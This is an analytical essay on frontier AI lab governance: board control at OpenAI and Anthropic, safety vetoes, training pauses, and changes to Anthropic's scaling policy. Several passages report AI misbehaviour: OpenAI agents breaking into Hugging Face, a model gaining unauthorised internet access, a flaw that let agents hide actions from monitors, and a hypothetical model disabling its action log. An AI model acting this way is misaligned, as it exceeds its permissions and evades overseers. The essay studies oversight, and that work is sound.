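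The spread of frontier safety frameworks after Anthropic published its own is better documented. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz credits the policy with leading OpenAI and Google DeepMind to write their own and lawmakers to take up the idea. Dubach, in *Two Anthropics*, objects that large labs under similar regulatory pressure might have developed similar policies anyway. The fact that Anthropic published first is consistent with both explanations. Testimony from the people who wrote the later frameworks would help settle the question, as would evidence that they copied details from Anthropic that no regulator had asked for.

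*Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* (CA23, 2026) calls the strategy deeply flawed but says Anthropic has probably improved some of its competitors' safety practices. This concession deserves more weight than Anthropic's own account because it comes from a critic.

A cautious lab's influence on its rivals can also lower standards. When Anthropic dropped its pause promise, some observers asked why any other lab should make one. An assessor should therefore count the practices that rivals abandoned after the cautious lab did, as well as those they adopted.

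### The benefit outweighs the added speed

Amodei accepts that being ahead speeds up the field. Zarkesh thinks Anthropic has done this by advancing the frontier, giving Chinese labs a better model to learn from, and pushing OpenAI and Google to focus on recursive self-improvement. *Does Anthropic shorten timelines, by working on automatic AI research?* adds that each new company aiming at AGI makes the goal look more real to others, who may then join the race for fear of missing out.

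In Gan's model, adding a fourth lab raised the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 81%, so the newcomer's good influence would have to reduce that higher risk by about 7% to break even. This figure is only an illustration, and the harm would be smaller if the newcomer's staff and money would otherwise have gone to the existing labs.

Nobody has measured either side of this balance for Anthropic. Amodei says the company's record validates the strategy, but he mainly lists things Anthropic gave up. Those sacrifices are evidence of sincerity, but we can infer little from them about whether the industry as a whole became safer.

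### It would stop if the work became too dangerous

Anthropic's handling of Mythos is the best available test of this premise. When the company announced the model in April 2026, Mythos led on 17 of the 18 benchmarks Anthropic reported, according to R&D World's *Claude Mythos leads 17 of 18 benchmarks Anthropic measured* (2026). It scored 77.8 on SWE-bench Pro, a programming test, compared with 57.7 for OpenAI's GPT-5.4.

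Anthropic's Mythos model could find unknown flaws in every major operating system and browser, as Mowshowitz explained in *Claude Mythos*. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave access only to selected partners, to let them repair important software before attackers had similar tools. It put Mythos-class models on general sale in June, once it had stronger safeguards against hacking. Amodei says that Anthropic probably gave up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead".

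Bau (2026) had found the race-to-the-top argument convenient, and compared Anthropic's decision to hold back its model with OpenAI's refusal to release GPT-2 in 2019. OpenAI had nothing at stake then, but Anthropic's model was the strongest anyone had announced.

Anthropic may have had less flattering reasons for restricting Mythos. According to R&D World, a shortage of computing power probably also influenced the decision. If so, a wide release would have earned less than it seems. Marcus, in *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, noted that Anthropic's valuation jumped after the warnings, and that two months later the company added some guardrails and sold the model to anyone who could pay. The restriction also failed to keep out an unauthorised group, which gained access to Mythos on the day of the announcement, according to Tech Trenches. An auditor could test these explanations by comparing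 Anthropic's spare computing capacity that spring with the dates when its new safeguards passed their tests.

Even on the most charitable reading, Anthropic only delayed a release. It continued development and could still use the model in its own research. The danger was concrete, and a few months of repairs could reduce it. Anthropic was also far enough ahead to wait and lose only part of its lead. The choice is harder for a lab that is level with its rivals and sees unclear signs that it may lose control of a model. Anthropic's revised policy no longer requires it to pause if it is not ahead, as City AM reported in *Anthropic ditches AI safety policy to keep up with OpenAI*.

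Amodei says Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed safe AI was possible. This is a much higher bar than finding one model too dangerous to continue with. Mowshowitz objects that Amodei does not explain how he would notice that it had been met. For the promise to mean much, the company would have to say what results would change its mind and who would judge them.

### The alternatives to leading

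A lab that leads has the most influence over other labs and, if its lead is long enough, time to spend on safety. CA23 predicts that Anthropic will end up with less than a month for this. The case for leading is stronger if rivals copy burdensome practices soon after the leader adopts them, and if the leader has used an earlier lead for safety work. The case is weaker if each of the leader's releases causes a rival to release its next model sooner.

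A cautious lab that stayed just behind the leaders would keep much of the influence of a leading lab while speeding up AI development less. After the labs signed commitments with the White House in September, Anthropic commented that "you can't do safety from second place". Calvin included this comment in his list of complaints. But Amodei says that the race to the top still works to some extent when a lab is behind the leaders.

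A lab that follows closely behind the leader can make the leader less careful, as in Armstrong and colleagues' model of an AI race. It may also find it hard to stick to a policy of staying behind. Zarkesh recalls that Anthropic was at first unsure whether to work on capabilities at all, then aimed to stay near the frontier without accelerating it, and finally came to see pushing it as desirable. Evidence that recruits and officials listen to the third-placed lab about as much as to the first would favour following, particularly if that lab had kept to its limits for several years.

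A group could also do safety research without building frontier models. Anthropic's founders doubted that this would be enough, and some experiments need a capable model. Vox described a team at Anthropic training a deceptive version of Claude to see which methods would remove the deception. But researchers can now run some such experiments on open models, which are only months behind the best closed ones, and embedded evaluators can study newer models inside the labs.

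One of Grace's calculations favours working only on safety, even when the rival is reckless. The rival puts all its effort into capability, and half the value of the player's safety work passes to it. The player has a 50% chance of winning if it does no safety work, and no chance if it does only safety work. With the other values Grace chose, including a 7% chance that an unsafe AI causes doom, working only on safety is still the better choice, because making the rival half safe is worth more than a chance of winning without much safety. This result depends on rivals using the research, so the relevant evidence is whether labs adopt outside methods and whether those methods still work on newer models.

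The last option is to abstain. Coxon argues that companies should not be making a decision this large, and that going ahead would require extraordinary confidence that no other option exists. He calls the attempt a "hubristic gamble". He hopes labs can coordinate, and asks researchers who say "it's happening anyway" to call for different conditions. Amodei rejects the comparison with gambling because he thinks developers' choices can make the risks very small.

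The blogger Scott Alexander supports a global pause but opposes telling careful companies and employees to stop on their own. He argues that if the pause never comes, their departure will leave the work to people who care less about safety. In *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, Mowshowitz replies that someone else's willingness to do a wrong thing does not excuse doing it, and that people who quit and raise the alarm make a pause more likely.

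They also disagree about how hard it is to align a very powerful system. Alexander puts the chance of doom at 25%, and thinks a really good attempt without a global pause would succeed more than 90% of the time. Mowshowitz is much less sure it would. Evidence that alignment methods fail as models improve would favour abstaining, because a careful developer would then be little safer than a careless one. Abstaining would also make more sense if there were signs that others would follow, such as rival labs slowing down after one withdrew or governments acting on the warnings of staff who left.

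Obsolete's *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* objects that nobody voted for companies to build the technology, and none of this evidence would answer that objection. Amodei has said he would accept some kind of joint oversight by democratic governments, but that it would take years to set up.

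## Giving someone the power to stop a project

A lab that promises to stop if its work becomes too dangerous needs a person or body with the authority to order it to stop, even when stopping will cost a great deal of money. Company law leaves most of this arrangement open. Founders and investors decide who chooses the directors and what the directors must consider. Directors and managers then divide up the decisions on training, internal deployment and release.

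### Who appoints the board

At most companies, the shareholders elect the directors, who hire and can dismiss the chief executive. Shareholders lose money when a product is late, so a lab worried about competitive pressure may want someone else to choose at least some of the directors.

OpenAI's business is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose charter also names a benefit to the public. A non-profit, the OpenAI Foundation, alone appoints the company's directors and can remove them, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). The attorneys general of Delaware and California secured these powers and other conditions in October 2025, in return for not opposing OpenAI's restructuring. OpenAI's first plan would have ended the non-profit's oversight of the business.

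The foundation has no shareholders, so its directors choose their own successors. Most of them may also sit on the company's board, because the conditions required only two foundation directors, one of them the chair of its safety committee, to stay off it by October 2026. Directors who sit on both boards may have to judge, for the foundation, decisions they made for the company. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) with OpenAI requires them to take yearly training on the duties they owe to each board, which is a weak remedy. Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the foundation's control is "illusory", because he saw no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business.

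The foundation can also give its control away. Its right to appoint directors comes with a special class of shares, and its board decides whether to keep them. The foundation must give California's attorney general at least 21 days' written notice before agreeing to a change of control or a change in the company's mission, but the agreement doesn't require the attorney general's consent.

Anthropic divides the choice between two bodies. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which chooses a majority of the directors, is meant to have five trustees with no financial stake in the company. The Trust cannot dismiss the chief executive, according to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* It would have to replace directors until a majority was willing to, and that could be too slow to stop a launch two weeks away.

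The stock market listing in November strengthened the founders' position. Their special share carries 50.1% of the general vote and also counts in electing the directors that the trust does not choose. It belongs to a company called Founder LLC, in which each founder has one vote, so any four of the seven can direct it. According to Financial Express, each founder has about 3.2% of the ordinary shares after the listing, which carry another 1.6% of the total vote. If all seven vote together, they have about 61% of the votes with about 22% of the ordinary shares. Other shareholders could not outvote them, whether they wanted faster releases or more caution. All seven hold senior jobs at Anthropic, so this part of the protection depends on the managers' own judgement.

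Because the trust controls the board, Nasdaq treats Anthropic as a "controlled company" and does not require it to have an independent nominating committee. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reported that Anthropic is using the exemption to put Daniela Amodei, its president and the chief executive's sister, on that committee. Once most of the founders have left and their special share is gone, directors will serve staggered three-year terms, which would slow a hostile takeover. OpenAI has postponed its own listing until at least 2027. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, gave safety concerns about increasingly capable systems as a reason, according to SmartAsset's *OpenAI Stock IPO*.

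Google DeepMind is a division of Google, whose parent, Alphabet, is an ordinary listed company with no foundation or trust above it. Alphabet's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, have long held a majority of the votes through shares that carry ten votes each. Outside investors therefore can't force the lab to hurry, but nobody appoints directors specifically to protect the public.

SpaceXAI is in a similar position inside SpaceX, which was about to list in June at a valuation of $1.8 trillion (Christopher, *What ChatGPT maker OpenAI’s IPO plans mean for the future*). The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* noted that this listing concentrated power with Elon Musk, while Anthropic's spreads it among seven people. A halt at SpaceXAI would probably need Musk's agreement. Directors of a company that also launches rockets or sells advertising may have little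 time to consider a model's test results. But the parent's other income makes it easier for the lab to skip a release.

### What directors owe, and to whom

Directors of an ordinary Delaware company have a legal duty to the company and its shareholders. They can still delay a dangerous product, because courts usually accept a reasonable argument that caution protects the company's long-term value. Their legal position is weaker if they admit that the delay will never benefit the company financially.

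Directors of a public benefit corporation have more freedom to stop a project, because they must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people the company affects and the company's stated public benefit. This duty allows them to order an expensive halt but does not require them to. Anthropic, a public benefit corporation, warned investors that it might delay or abandon opportunities even if this lowered the value of their shares in the near term.

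Delaware law lets shareholders, but not members of the public, sue over how the directors strike this balance. Shareholders must hold at least 2% of the shares or, at a listed company, shares worth at least $2 million if that is less. At Anthropic's $1.5 trillion valuation, 2% is worth $30 billion, so listing the company allowed far smaller investors to sue. They may complain that it neglects either safety or profit.

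On safety and security, the directors of OpenAI's company must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. The foundation's directors also owe their duties to the mission. Delaware's attorney general acts for a non-profit's beneficiaries, which in OpenAI's case means all of humanity, and can go to court when members of the public can't.

What directors may consider depends on whether they count a decision as a safety question. If managers propose to shorten testing by two weeks to beat a rival, the directors may weigh the profits only if they treat the proposal as a matter of launch timing rather than safety. An auditor could see from the board minutes which view they took.

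### The dismissal and return of Sam Altman

In 2023 OpenAI's board had unusual formal independence. A non-profit controlled the business, and its directors had no duty to increase profits for shareholders. On 17 November they fired Sam Altman, the chief executive, saying he had lost their confidence but giving no specific example. He returned to the job five days later, and Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, who had voted to remove him, left the board.

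TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI's Mistakes* attributes the reversal to a pressure campaign by Microsoft, venture capitalists and OpenAI's own staff. Microsoft, which was OpenAI's main investor and supplied its computing power, offered jobs to Altman and anyone who wanted to follow him. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to accept. If they had left, Microsoft would have gained OpenAI's researchers and the directors would have controlled a company with almost no staff. Many employees also owned equity in OpenAI, and the dismissal endangered its valuation of more than $80 billion.

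The investors and staff could make the dismissal too damaging to carry through. The investors therefore did not need to vote the directors out, which they had no power to do, and nobody overturned the dismissal in court.

The dismissal of OpenAI's chief executive is an imperfect guide to what would happen if a board halted a dangerous model. WilmerHale, the law firm that reviewed the events for OpenAI, concluded that the dismissal did not arise from concerns about product safety or the pace of development. The directors might have won over more of the staff if they could have shown them a failed test. Holding back one model for a month also threatens people's pay and loyalties less than removing a popular chief executive.

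A board can prepare for resistance before it might have to use its power. It can decide what evidence it would show the staff and who would run the company in the meantime, and check that the lab's computing contracts would survive a halt. OpenAI's directors named an interim chief executive, but she soon joined the effort to bring Altman back.

That weekend, Anthropic's general counsel, Brian Israel, told worried investors and customers that the same thing could not happen there. Anthropic's structure is different, but its staff could also threaten to leave, and it buys much of its computing power from Amazon and Google. Its trust has never had to replace directors against the founders' wishes. If it did, it would also now be opposing the people who hold most of the general shareholder vote.

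### Who decides, and who can halt the work

A board meets too rarely to supervise a training run, so a lab also needs rules for its managers and staff. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a Safety Advisory Group reviews test results and safeguards and makes a recommendation. The chief executive, or someone he names, appoints the group's members for one-year terms and makes the final decision, including whether to accept any remaining risk. He can also decide without the group, which cannot block a decision by delaying it. The board can reverse his decisions. The group has the final say only on whether the framework covers a model when that is unclear.

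The foundation's Safety and Security Committee ranks above the chief executive. It can halt a release even if the model is within the framework's risk limits, and a contract between the foundation and the company must give it an effective right to approve the company's actions on safety. Robert Bartlett, a law professor at Stanford, told LAist that the deal is meant to give the committee a "pretty active role".

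Paul Christiano joined the committee in September. While at OpenAI, he had helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard method of training language models on people's ratings. The Chinese news site 凤凰网's *OpenAI宣布知名AI末日论者加入董事会 安全审查持续收紧* (2026) quoted him as saying that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. His presence makes the committee less likely to approve everything it receives, though he is only one member.

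The written power to halt names releases. The committee also oversees how OpenAI develops its models, so it could probably demand changes to a training run, but the agreement with California does not say in so many words that it may stop one. This gap matters because a model can do damage before its release, as the break-in at Hugging Face in July proved. OpenAI's rules for the three stages are roughly as follows:

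| Stage | Who decides | Who or what else can stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Chief executive or delegate | Safety, security and research staff, after an alert they cannot explain |
| Internal deployment | Chief executive or delegate | The same staff; for Astra-based models, also a failed alignment test |
| Release | Chief executive or delegate | The foundation's Safety and Security Committee |

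After the break-in, OpenAI gave staff the power to pause work, as described in its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Automated monitors watch models that use tools during training and evaluation. If the monitors detect a likely breach of a critical security boundary, they page the safety, security and research teams. The teams have 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

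This reverses the usual burden of proof. The advisory group must persuade the chief executive to stop, but after an alert the staff must find good grounds to continue. The rule works only if the monitors detect the problem. In October METR and Redwood Research reported a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), OpenAI told the two organisations it had patched the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes.

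Anthropic gives much of the responsibility to one person, the responsible scaling officer. Under the October 2024 version of its safety policy, this officer and the chief executive approve training and deployment decisions after considering the test results. The officer also handles reports of policy breaches and must tell the board about serious ones.

Anthropic gave the job that month to Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and its chief science officer. A founder has the standing to stop a project without fearing for his job. But Kaplan also helps lead the research he might have to stop, and he owns as much of the company as the other founders. An officer from outside the research side would have fewer conflicts of interest and probably less influence. A lab could make up for some of the lost influence by requiring the board's consent to dismiss the officer or cut the officer's staff.

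Anthropic's board also has a safety and risk committee. As of the October filing, its members were Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Neither is an AI researcher, so they depend on others to interpret test results.

### When labs have halted work

OpenAI stopped some of its work twice in 2026. After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, it cut off models in its research clusters whose tools let them run code or reach the internet. For two weeks, it also paused reinforcement learning (the stage in which a model learns by trial and reward) on the latest models it meant to release. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that the largest planned run stayed on hold longer, while smaller training runs and evaluations continued.

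Meanwhile OpenAI was testing Astra, a model that had played no part in the break-in. After several days, on the night of 6 August, the company concluded that it could not rule out "Critical" hacking ability, the highest level in its framework. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). At that level the framework requires safeguards during development as well as before release, so OpenAI paused any work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), this might be the first time a frontier lab had committed to slowing one of its models over hacking risks.

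OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). On 1 September it confirmed that Astra had reached the Critical level, and it released the model two days later with extra safeguards and limits on its most advanced hacking abilities. Internally, Astra-based models must now pass alignment tests before staff may use them, and then go through a period of restricted use, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

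The second halt followed an incident on 2 September, when an internal research model gained limited internet access through a configuration error. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* reported that OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models as a result. OpenAI resumed on 1 October after an 11-day pause, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*. The pause therefore began around 20 September, about 18 days after the incident and 17 days after Astra's release. The gap may have a good explanation, such as late discovery. An auditor should ask when the staff, the chief executive and the safety committee each learned of the incident.

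OpenAI reported that these halts caused large expenses and delays to its research, and it estimated that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of running the models it watches. The halts were short and partial. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was stopping altogether. Anthropic argued that its guardrails prevent the kind of behaviour that could require such a pause.

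OpenAI did not say in its August and September posts who ordered the first pause. Zico Kolter, the Carnegie Mellon professor who chairs the foundation's safety committee, had not commented publicly on the incidents by 10 September, according to 凤凰网. The managers may have decided on their own, in which case the pause is evidence of their caution but not of the committee's strength. There is no public evidence in any of these cases that a board or committee overruled a chief executive who wanted to go ahead.

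### Who checks that the rules were followed

Banks and other large companies often divide responsibility for risk into "three lines". The people who run the work form the first line and must manage the risks they create. The second line sets limits on those risks and challenges the first line's decisions. Internal audit, the third line, checks whether the other two are doing their jobs, and it reports to the board so that the managers it examines cannot suppress its findings.

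At an AI lab, the research team might test a model for hacking ability, and a risk team would ask whether the test was hard enough. Months later, internal auditors would pick five launches and compare the tested and shipped versions of each model. They would also look for test results that arrived after the decision to launch and for exceptions nobody signed.

Labs can have good reasons to combine safety and research. In July OpenAI put its safety teams under Mia Glaese, who became vice president of research and safety. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure* (2026) quoted a memo in which the chief research officer, Mark Chen, said that faster training and shorter release cycles had made coordination harder. Chen wanted safety staff involved earlier in decisions about models and launches. The Financial Times also reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness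 team, which assessed catastrophic risks. According to Constantin's *OpenAI preparedness team* (2026), OpenAI disputed this and said that the team remained.

Safety staff who work beside the researchers hear about problems sooner, but the person who sets their pay and promotions is also responsible for research progress. A lab can get some early warning and some independence by placing safety staff in the research teams and having a board committee hire and dismiss the head of risk.

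The third line is harder to find in OpenAI's published rules. Under the California agreement, the company's board must have an audit and risk committee consisting only of independent directors, which gives internal auditors somebody to report to. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet its legal duties in California and the European Union, commits the company to assessing the framework at least once a year. The legal department considers what should go into that assessment and oversees changes to the framework. This is second-line work, because the department would partly be reviewing rules it had helped to write.

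Internal auditors at a lab also need technical staff. An accountant can confirm that the right person signed a test report but not that the test would have caught a dangerous model. Outside evaluators can supply some of the technical skill, though they see only what the lab agrees to show them.

### A dangerous result two weeks before launch

Imagine a lab that plans to launch a model on 15 March. On 1 March its testers give the model 40 long programming tasks, and in six of them it switches off the log that records its actions. Engineers have a patch ready by 6 March. They repeat the 40 tasks, and the model leaves the log on every time.

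A run of 40 tasks with no failures is weaker evidence than it sounds, because it would happen about one time in 20 even if the true failure rate were 7%. A run of 400 tasks with no failures would bring the plausible rate below 1%, but it would take until 17 March.

In a lab with only an advisory committee, the committee recommends waiting for the longer test. The chief executive knows that a rival will launch on 20 March. He looks at the clean result from 40 tasks, accepts the remaining risk and keeps the release date of 15 March. The committee can do nothing more under its rules. The board could reverse his decision, but it next meets on 25 March, ten days after the model is released, and no rule requires anyone to call the directors sooner.

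In a lab where the safety officer has a real veto, the release system will not ship a model without the officer's signature. The officer refuses to sign, and also restricts the model's internal use at once because the lab's engineers have been using it to write code. The chief executive appeals to the board's safety committee, which must meet within three days and give its reasons in writing. The committee supports the officer.

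The longer test finds five failures in 400 tasks, a rate of 1.25%. At that rate, a 40-task test has about a 60% chance of finding no failures, so the first clean result was not very surprising. The engineers find and fix a second fault, the lab repeats the long test, and the model launches on 31 March, 16 days late and 11 days after the rival.

A cautious chief executive at the first lab could have ordered the same delay. The veto matters when the chief executive isn't cautious, because he then can't launch without convincing someone he does not control. But if the longer test had found nothing, the lab would have lost two days of sales to what many of its staff would have thought was excessive caution, and the officer would find it harder to refuse the next time.

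Managers can get round even a strong veto. They can call the launch a "preview" so that it does not count as a release, give the officer so few testers that results arrive too late to use, or replace the officer. The rules should therefore cover any use of the model outside the test team, guarantee the officer a budget, and stop managers from dismissing the officer without the board committee's consent. The committee should also see every refusal and appeal. If several years pass without a refusal, its members should find out whether the models were all safe or the officer had given up refusing unsafe ones.

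## Writing safety commitments that survive competition

A safety officer can refuse a launch more easily if the lab has already written down which test results would stop one. Frontier safety frameworks do this through if-then commitments, which require a lab to have certain safeguards in place if a model reaches a capability threshold. METR introduced the idea in 2023, and Anthropic was the first company to adopt it. The hard part is writing a commitment that a lab will still keep when a rival is about to overtake it.

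### How an if-then commitment works

The lab first identifies a way its models could cause severe harm, then decides what a model would have to be able to do for the danger to become serious. One threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) is the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, make and use chemical or biological weapons that could do catastrophic damage.

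The lab then has to test its models often enough to notice them approaching the threshold. If it tests only in January and July, a model could cross the threshold in March and spend four months in use without the right safeguards. The first version of Anthropic's policy required tests every three months, with enough margin for a sixfold increase in scale.

Testers also have to bring out everything the model can do. A model that fails a task at the first attempt may succeed if it can reason step by step, or if testers take the best of 20 answers. Anthropic's log of changes to the policy (2026) includes an admission from October 2024 that some of its tests had left out basic techniques like these.

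If a model reaches the threshold, the lab must apply the matching safeguards. For the weapons threshold, Anthropic uses filters that block dangerous requests and answers, checks on which customers may bypass the filters, and security controls against theft of the model's weights. If the safeguards aren't ready, the lab stops training or release until they are. Without this pause commitment, a lab can find that a model is dangerous and still continue training or releasing it.

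### From one company to twelve, and into law

In May 2024, at an international AI summit in Seoul, 16 companies voluntarily promised to publish policies of this kind and not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks below the limits they had set. Four more companies joined later. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists 12 published policies as of December 2025, from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI, Nvidia, Cohere, G42, Magic and Naver. At least eight of the 20 signatories therefore had no policy on METR's list.

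The policies also differ in what they commit companies to halt. METR found that nine set conditions for halting release and eight set conditions for halting development, but only six did both. Amazon and xAI, for example, set conditions for halting release but not development, and Cohere set no conditions for either. The six include Anthropic, which dropped its pause commitment after METR made the comparison.

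Legislators then built on the labs' documents. California's SB-53 requires large developers to write, publish and follow a framework that describes how they set thresholds, but it largely lets them choose the thresholds.

### Anthropic's pause commitment and its escape clause

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without safeguards that keep the risk acceptable. Many readers took this as a binding promise to pause.

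The policy also had an escape clause, a term that lets a lab relax its safeguards if a rival goes ahead without equivalent ones. Williams and Freund traced how the clause broadened. The September 2023 version applied only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe that Anthropic's own AI could help prevent. From October 2024, the clause applied if another developer was on track to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic could then lower its own, and promised to press the US government to regulate the danger.

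The wider clause covered ordinary competitors, and Anthropic could invoke it based on a forecast. Suppose two labs have the same clause, both expect to reach a threshold in March, and each thinks the other's security is too weak. Each can cite the other and lower its safeguards in February without breaking its own policy.

Anthropic also changed the safeguards it required. In May 2025, when it first released models with its new weapons filters, it amended a footnote so that the matching security standard no longer had to protect against sophisticated insiders, such as a skilled employee trying to steal a model. Anthropic called the revision minor, but a requirement is less binding if the lab can edit it just as it starts to apply.

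### What version 3.0 changed

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's safety policy took effect on 24 February 2026. Anthropic removed the language that implied a pause, and separated what it will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Its own commitments include keeping its existing protections against weapons misuse. The old policy would have required security strong enough to stop a foreign state from stealing the weights of more capable models, but the new one only recommends this to the industry.

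Much of what Anthropic now promises depends on its rivals. The first three rows below come from an appendix to the policy, and the last follows from what the appendix leaves out. "Highly capable" means past the threshold for automating AI research.

| Situation | Anthropic's promise | Will it delay its own work? |
|---|---|---|
| Clear evidence that no rival will soon have a highly capable model | Require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | Yes, while it believes it has a significant lead |
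| Strong evidence that every rival with such a model can make a strong safety argument | Match or exceed the rivals' overall risk reduction | Yes, until it has done so |
| Strong evidence that one rival has a better safeguard, at similar cost | Make a significant effort to match it | Not necessarily |
| Close rivals, at least one without a strong safety argument | Nothing specific | Not required |

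The last row is probably closest to the situation in December 2026, when the top three labs' scores on public tests were a few points apart.

Williams and Freund point out that the starting point has also changed. Under the old policy, Anthropic began with strong safeguards and could lower them if rivals had weaker ones. It now begins with weaker safeguards and adds to them if rivals do the same or if it has a clear lead. If every lab adopted the old rule, they would all start out careful and stay careful until one of them defected, whereas under the new rule they would all start at the lower level and wait for another lab to add safeguards first.

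To compensate, Anthropic promised two kinds of document. A Frontier Safety Roadmap lists what Anthropic describes as public goals, rather than hard commitments, for security, alignment, safeguards and policy. A Risk Report, due every three to six months, assesses the overall danger from Anthropic's models, including some used only internally, and explains why the company went ahead with them. The chief executive and the responsible scaling officer normally approve the report. If the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that rivals create similar dangers anyway, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve the report.

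### The reasons and the objections

Anthropic's first reason for the change was the collective action problem. It argued that if it fell behind less careful labs, it would also lose its ability to do safety research, but acknowledged that this had not yet happened.

The second reason was that the old policy gave Anthropic an incentive not to find danger. Declaring that a model had crossed a threshold could trigger very expensive safeguards or a pause. On 10 February, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross its threshold for automating the work of a junior researcher, but admitted that ruling this out was getting harder and depended on more subjective judgement than it would like. Two weeks later, it removed that threshold and its promise to publish a full safety argument for any model that crossed it. The timing is consistent with Anthropic escaping either a bad incentive or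 a requirement that was about to apply.

Mowshowitz relays the objection that Anthropic's experiment in governing itself is failing if the company can't trust itself to measure a model accurately when the result could trigger a pause. A lab with this problem could keep its pause commitment and let an outsider decide whether a model has crossed the threshold for pausing.

Other critics said that people had relied on the promise when making important decisions, including where to work. Some recalled Anthropic's staff assuring them that it was binding. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite and is married to Anthropic's president, replied that the company had always been able to revise the policy and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. He conceded that people could easily have got the impression that the promise was binding. But he said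 he had always expected a new kind of policy to change fundamentally, and had seen few specific accounts of who had promised what to whom.

Karnofsky had seen voluntary commitments mainly as a route to regulation, but by February he thought strong enough regulation was unlikely. Williams and Freund answer that if only regulation can solve the problem, Anthropic should have been campaigning harder for it. They accept that the escape clause made the old promise conditional, but the clause was in a footnote, and they fault Anthropic for not correcting the impression that the pause was binding.

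They thought Anthropic had three options: keep the promise and fall behind, keep it and invoke the escape clause, or drop it openly. Invoking the clause would have rewarded the company for arguing that it added little danger, even when it added a lot. They preferred that Anthropic drop the promise and be honest about its constraints, partly because they had never thought it likely to pause. They still expect the change to make releases with unacceptable risks more likely, and they worry that other labs will use it as an excuse to weaken their own policies.

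In the clearest case since then, however, an if-then commitment did slow a leading lab that had close rivals. OpenAI partially paused Astra in August 2026 under its own framework, although it was also dealing with the break-in at Hugging Face.

### How the new policy has worked

Risk Reports have given outsiders a good deal of new information. In August, Anthropic disclosed that its biological weapons filters had not run on 133 million chats by contractors between May 2025 and April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic also raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz admitted to wrongly doubting the value of these reports. Most of the filtering lapse happened under the old policy, whose firmer promise did not prevent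 it.

The reports' conclusions have been less reliable than their disclosures. In February, Anthropic argued that the catastrophic risk from its models automating research was very low. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the report did not adequately support this claim. METR (2026) expected Anthropic to update the public version. The policy requires outside review only when a report covers a highly capable model and has significant redactions.

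Anthropic revised the policy four times between April and July. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can now request an outside review and must approve the reviewers. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the company also says it would "strongly consider" a pause in situations its commitments do not cover. But it now promises staff less access to its Risk Reports. In version 3.0 it promised unredacted reports to everyone with regular clearance, while in version 3.4 it promises them to at least 200 employees and a lightly redacted version to the others.

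Version 3.4 gives two ways to reach the threshold for automated AI research. Either Anthropic's models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or Anthropic observes or expects a doubling in the pace of progress that is plausibly due in large part to AI. If a normal year multiplies a model's effective scale by 9, a year at double the pace would multiply it by about 81 (9 × 9).

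On 10 November, Anthropic told investors that it had met this threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compared this with the August Risk Report, in which Anthropic had put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the private version of the report. METR thought it was plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by mid-July, though most of the researchers involved leaned towards thinking it had not.

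METR published a fuller study on 5 November. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reported that METR researcher Ajeya Cotra concluded that Anthropic seemed to have crossed the threshold already. Anthropic made its declaration five days later. It had already warned investors that it might soon meet the threshold, but it is unclear whether it would have declared as readily if outsiders had not been examining its data.

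Readers can't check the forecasts behind the declaration, because Anthropic redacted much of the evidence. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this makes METR's work harder to verify, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He argued that publishing the details would help other labs speed up.

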